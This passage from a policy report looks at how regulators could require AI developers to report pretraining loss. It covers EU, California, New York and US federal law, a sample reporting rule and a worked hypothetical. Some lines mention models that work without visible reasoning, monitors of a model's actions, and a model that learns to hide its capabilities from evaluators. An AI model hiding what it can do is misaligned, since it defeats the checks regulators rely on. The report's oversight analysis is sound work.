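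Clinical trials deal with this better because the committee usually agrees on a charter before it sees any results. The charter sets out when the committee will meet, what it will see, how it will judge the evidence and who will receive its recommendation. A regulator that receives loss curves could also plan its response to each alarm in advance. If a forecast fell far below the earlier trend, for example, a named official might have ten days to question the company, and the agency's head might then have to decide in writing whether to order an evaluation. The agency could still make the wrong decision, but a later investigator could see who had the data and what they did with it.

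## What would a reporting rule require, and does existing law already allow it?

No current law in the EU, California or New York explicitly requires companies to report pretraining loss. The European Commission could probably request it in some circumstances, and US officials could have asked for it under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

| Channel | Does it cover loss data? | Could officials ask for them? | Who receives the reports? |
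|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not by name | Yes, to check compliance | The Commission's AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Partly, through scaling laws | Yes, under the Act | The AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Only if a company chooses to include them | No express power | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not by name | Perhaps, under future rules | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
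| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | Not by name | Yes | Department of Commerce |
| US pre-release testing | No | Only if the company agrees | Department of Commerce and other agencies |
| White House accord of 2026 | No | No | The company's own board |

### The European Union

Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. An annex lists the required contents, including the training method, the data, the compute and what the model is designed to optimise. A company could meet that last requirement by writing that it trained the model to predict the next token, without giving the loss. The documentation for the most capable models must also include evaluation results. Officials could argue that these results include loss on held-out data, but the annex is unclear on this.

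Article 91 lets the Commission request this documentation and any additional information it needs to assess whether a company is complying with the Act. The Commission must explain the purpose of its request and set a deadline. A company that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission could therefore ask for a loss curve if it doubted a company's account of what a model can do. Asking every company for every curve each quarter would be harder to justify, because that would do more to track the pace of progress than to check compliance. A panel of independent scientists, whose work includes alerting the AI Office to systemic risks, can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for that work.

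Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets, request only data that are strictly necessary, and delete the data when they no longer need them. Companies would welcome these protections, but the deletion requirement complicates a warning system, which has to compare new figures with old ones. The Commission would have to state from the start that it needed the data to follow a trend over several years.

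A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's compute threshold, and it can learn this before training ends. The developer could send a loss forecast with that notice, although the Act doesn't require one.

The Code of Practice, published in 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each new model around the time of its release. The report should cover developments that could change the risks from other companies' models, such as scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve capabilities. No other current rule comes as close to covering loss data. But a company could describe the scaling law in words, and the AI Office would learn of it late. Maheshwari and colleagues point out that Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing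 it.

### California and New York

California already has a confidential channel for reports about unreleased models. *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public, according to a California Assembly analysis, but legislators replaced this with confidential summaries.

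The secrecy rules would suit loss data. Only staff with a specific need may see the risk assessment summaries, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. But a loss curve isn't a risk assessment, so companies don't have to send one. The state's reporting portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, takes only these summaries and reports of critical safety incidents. No clause in the law lets the office demand the data behind a summary.

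*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the problem the law tries to solve. If governments act too early, they may entrench bad rules, but if they wait for proof, people may get hurt. SB 53 therefore relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose evidence about them, while government bodies check their claims. For internal use, the checking is weak because the office sees only a summary. Ziosi also wants California to strengthen its capacity for evaluations and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

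The law may not cover most of the relevant models. It defines a frontier model by a threshold of training compute, including compute used for reinforcement learning. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below that threshold, a gap the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had foreseen. Anthropic may report on those models anyway, but the law doesn't seem to require it. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after.

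California may soon ask for more. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations for independent testing at every stage of training, more transparency about automated AI research, and the power to order an emergency shutdown. Evaluators working inside a company during pretraining would have good reason to look at the pretraining loss. But these are only recommendations, and Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that neither of the state's two new laws on AI auditing requires a developer to undergo an audit.

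New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and Illinois laws as laws that rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Like California's SB 53, the act requires reports on risks from internal use and doesn't mention loss. It also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which already handles confidential data from banks and insurers. The office can write rules, but a company might challenge a rule that added loss curves to the reports.

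### Federal policy in the United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closer to a standing duty to report. It used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models tell the government about current and planned training runs, their security measures and the results of safety tests. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports covering runs planned for the next six months. Companies would then have had 30 days to answer questions from officials. The proposal didn't list loss among the topics, but officials could have asked about it. The department never finished the rule.

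Federal oversight now depends mostly on voluntary testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the government test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had been submitting theirs since 2024. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* explains that the testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can't compel disclosure or delay a release. A company could include its loss curves in what it submits, but the office couldn't require it to.

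A June executive order, summarised in Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), then directed agencies to create a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The administration has kept the framework private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that developers can submit a model up to 30 days before release, and that officials want it as close to launch-ready as possible, not an early checkpoint. A review at that stage suits a final safety test but comes far too late to give an early warning from pretraining.

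The Center for American Progress argues that this arrangement works like a licensing regime, although Congress never authorised one. If so, officials may have enough informal influence to obtain loss data, but no law would clearly protect the secrets a company handed over.

The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't send information to the government at all. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

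1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

Loss could be part of the first layer, and the board might see it. But the accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei called it only a start. The accord mentions possible future laws, and the companies promised to meet regularly to set standards, which could include a common way of measuring loss.

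Congress is considering a stronger rule, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would require large developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of internal-use risks every three months. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier, who could see unredacted records and would report to the department at least every six months. The verifier could ask for loss curves if they were reasonably necessary for its assessment, but the department might see only the verifier's conclusions.

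The bill starts with the same compute threshold as California and lets the department raise it but not lower it, even though the threshold should fall as training methods improve.

### A sample rule

The rule below is one way to fill the gap. It requires reports but sets no limit on loss.

| Question | Sample rule |
|---|---|
| Who reports? | Any developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, or that plans a run above the EU's compute threshold |
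| On which runs? | Every pretraining run with at least a tenth of the compute of the developer's largest, and any run it expects to beat its best loss |
| Which figures does it send? | The forecast final loss with a range, the planned training-run curve, a reading halfway through and the final loss, which extends the model-to-model trend |
| What stays at the company? | The scaling-law fits and the full training-run curve, which inspectors can read there |
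| On what text? | The company's own fixed held-out data, plus a shared test for each finished base model |
| When? | 30 days before the run, halfway through it, and within a week of its end; also a list of all runs every quarter |
| What about post-training? | The compute used for reinforcement learning, and scores on fixed tasks before staff use the model and again before release |
| What is urgent? | A forecast fall more than twice what the trend predicts, or a measured loss below the forecast range; the company reports either within 72 hours |
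| Who reads the reports? | A small technical team, with a log of everyone who opens a file |
| What may the team do? | Ask questions, inspect records, order an evaluation and alert other agencies, but not stop training or use of the model |

The spending test comes from the FRONTIER Act, which combines it with a revenue test. The spending test would cover a rich company even if its efficient methods kept every run below the compute threshold. Without the quarterly list, officials couldn't tell whether a company that reported no runs had trained nothing or had failed to report. Companies would also keep the underlying records for five years, as SB 53 already requires for information they redact from published documents.

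The rule uses all three kinds of curve, but the company doesn't share the scaling-law fits, which would help a competitor most. It reports the forecast based on them instead.

### One model, from forecast to release

A company might have finished pretraining its last base model last August, with a loss of 0.80. If the loss of its base models has been falling by 0.03 a year, the trend predicts 0.77 for this August.

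On 1 March the company reports that it will start a four-month run in April and expects a final loss of 0.73, with a range of 0.72 to 0.74. A fall of 0.07 would be more than twice what the trend predicts, so the report counts as urgent. An official asks whether the improvement comes from more compute or a better method. The company replies that its old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to reach 0.73, and the new run will use 3 × 10^25. Two inspectors read the scaling laws at the company's office and find that the new method already works in small runs.

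The regulator still doesn't know whether the model will be dangerous. But it can reserve evaluators for August, and it asks which of the company's safeguards depend on reading the model's chain of thought.

On 1 June the company reports a loss of 0.81, which is worse than that of last year's finished model. The planned curve also shows 0.81 at this point because the company hasn't yet lowered the learning rate, so officials have no reason to relax.

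Pretraining ends on 1 August with a loss of 0.71, below the forecast range, so the company files a second urgent report. The evaluators test the model on documents they had held back and find the same improvement, so the test text probably did not leak into the training data. The method seems to help more in a large run than it did in small ones.

The evaluators then test a version with light post-training. It solves 45% of a set of security tasks (the previous model solved 20%) and can complete 15-minute tasks without writing down its reasoning. Staff plan to use the model for AI research from 1 September. The regulator has no power to stop them, but it alerts the government's cybersecurity agency and asks the company for a written account of its safeguards. The company adds a monitor that checks the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

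Under the current federal framework, government testers would receive the model around 2 October, ahead of a 1 November release. Staff would have been using it for a month by then, and the regulator would have had the loss forecast for seven months.

A less cooperative company might have changed nothing. The sample rule gives officials no way to respond to that, so they would need another law, such as one granting the emergency power that California's recommendations propose.

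### False alarms and a shortage of staff

Most urgent reports would probably be false alarms. Suppose eight companies each make three large runs a year and send three readings per run, for a total of 72 readings a year. If 3% of them cause a false alarm, the regulator gets about two false alarms a year. If an important jump happens once a year and the rule catches it 80% of the time, about 27% of the alarms will be real.

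This is acceptable under the sample rule because an alarm leads only to questions and checks. The team should record what caused each alarm and adjust the triggers once a year, so that officials don't grow used to alarms, as happened in aviation. For example, it could stop treating a longer training run as urgent if the company had announced it in advance.

A regulator without enough skilled staff would get little from a reporting rule. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has completed more than 40 evaluations, has fewer than 200 staff, while the companies it tests employ many thousands. Politics can make recruitment harder. The Next Web reports that the White House pushed out one director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days.

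The routine work would be manageable, though. Software can plot 72 readings, and if two inspectors spent a week on each of the 24 runs, they would work 48 weeks between them, about one full-time job. Judging a company's explanation is harder, because officials have to know enough about pretraining to recognise a bad one. People with that knowledge are in demand. Of those who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, but another has gone to Anthropic and an adviser to OpenAI.

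The regulator could charge the companies to pay for outside experts. The FRONTIER Act already proposes charging large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them. If a government can't hire a few qualified people, it would do better to let embedded evaluators read the curves and report their concerns, because collecting data that nobody understands would provide no warning and create a target for thieves.

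### Reports that reassure, and developers who don't report

A normal loss report can make people feel safer than they should. Under the sample rule, OpenAI's o3 would have raised no pretraining alarm because its loss was almost the same as GPT-4o's. The post-training reports are meant to catch such cases, but they arrive later and depend on choosing the right tasks. They might still miss a model that had learned to hide what it can do.

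Officials could reduce this danger by never cancelling an evaluation because the loss looks unremarkable. The law could also forbid companies to advertise that a regulator had reviewed their loss data. SB 53 already prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and that ban might apply to a company that presented a normal loss as proof of safety. These measures would do more to limit misleading public claims than to change what officials privately assume.

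Gaps in coverage are harder to fix. Nolan reports that the federal framework appears to leave out open-weight models, including some from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that are nearly as capable as the leading American models. The EU can regulate foreign developers that offer their models in Europe, and its documentation duties apply to the most capable models even if their weights are open. An American state or agency would struggle to make a company in China disclose a forecast. A small developer with unusually efficient methods could also stay below both the spending and compute thresholds.

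When a developer releases a base model's weights, the regulator can measure the model's loss and add it to the trend. This gives no advance notice, and some developers release only the finished model. Reports from leading companies would still help, because the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. A large fall in loss at a leading company therefore suggests what others may be able to build later. Governments could use those months to fix vulnerable software, even if they never learn what the other developers are training.

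The reply fails if a developer that doesn't report takes the lead. The regulator might then see ordinary figures from every company it watches and conclude that progress was steady. It could look for other signs, such as large chip purchases or surprisingly strong released models, but it would have no loss forecast for that developer.

### A pilot, a duty to answer or a standing duty

A voluntary pilot could start soonest. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has agreements with five companies and could ask them to share loss forecasts in return for a written promise of confidentiality. The pilot should focus on forecasts, since OpenAI and Anthropic have already published their trends. After a year, officials would know how accurate the forecasts were and could replace the example's guessed 3% with a measured rate of false alarms. But companies can leave such agreements at any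 time, even when a forecast is worrying.

A rule could require companies to answer regulators' requests for information. The EU has a version of this in Article 91. Complying would be little work for companies, and they would keep most of their secret data. But officials must know when to ask. A regulator that grew suspicious in November 2026 could have requested OpenAI's forecasts from the previous year and learned what the company had expected, but the loss would already have fallen. Regular requests, perhaps before every large run, would work better where the law allows them. Companies would also have to keep old records, since regulators might otherwise have nothing to request.

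A standing duty would require every company to report its loss figures on the same schedule, whether or not anyone suspected a problem. This would give officials a baseline and make it harder for them to single out one company. It would also require the most work from companies and officials and take the longest to introduce. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Congress would first have to add loss to the FRONTIER Act, and if the bill then passed, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up its reporting channel. In California, Moses notes, new laws usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote for them to take effect sooner.

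A California bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. At OpenAI's 2026 pace, loss would fall by about 0.17 before then. The company's unreleased model was at 0.732 in November, so its successors would fall below the range that worries Pachocki, 0.68 to 0.70, long before the first report was due.
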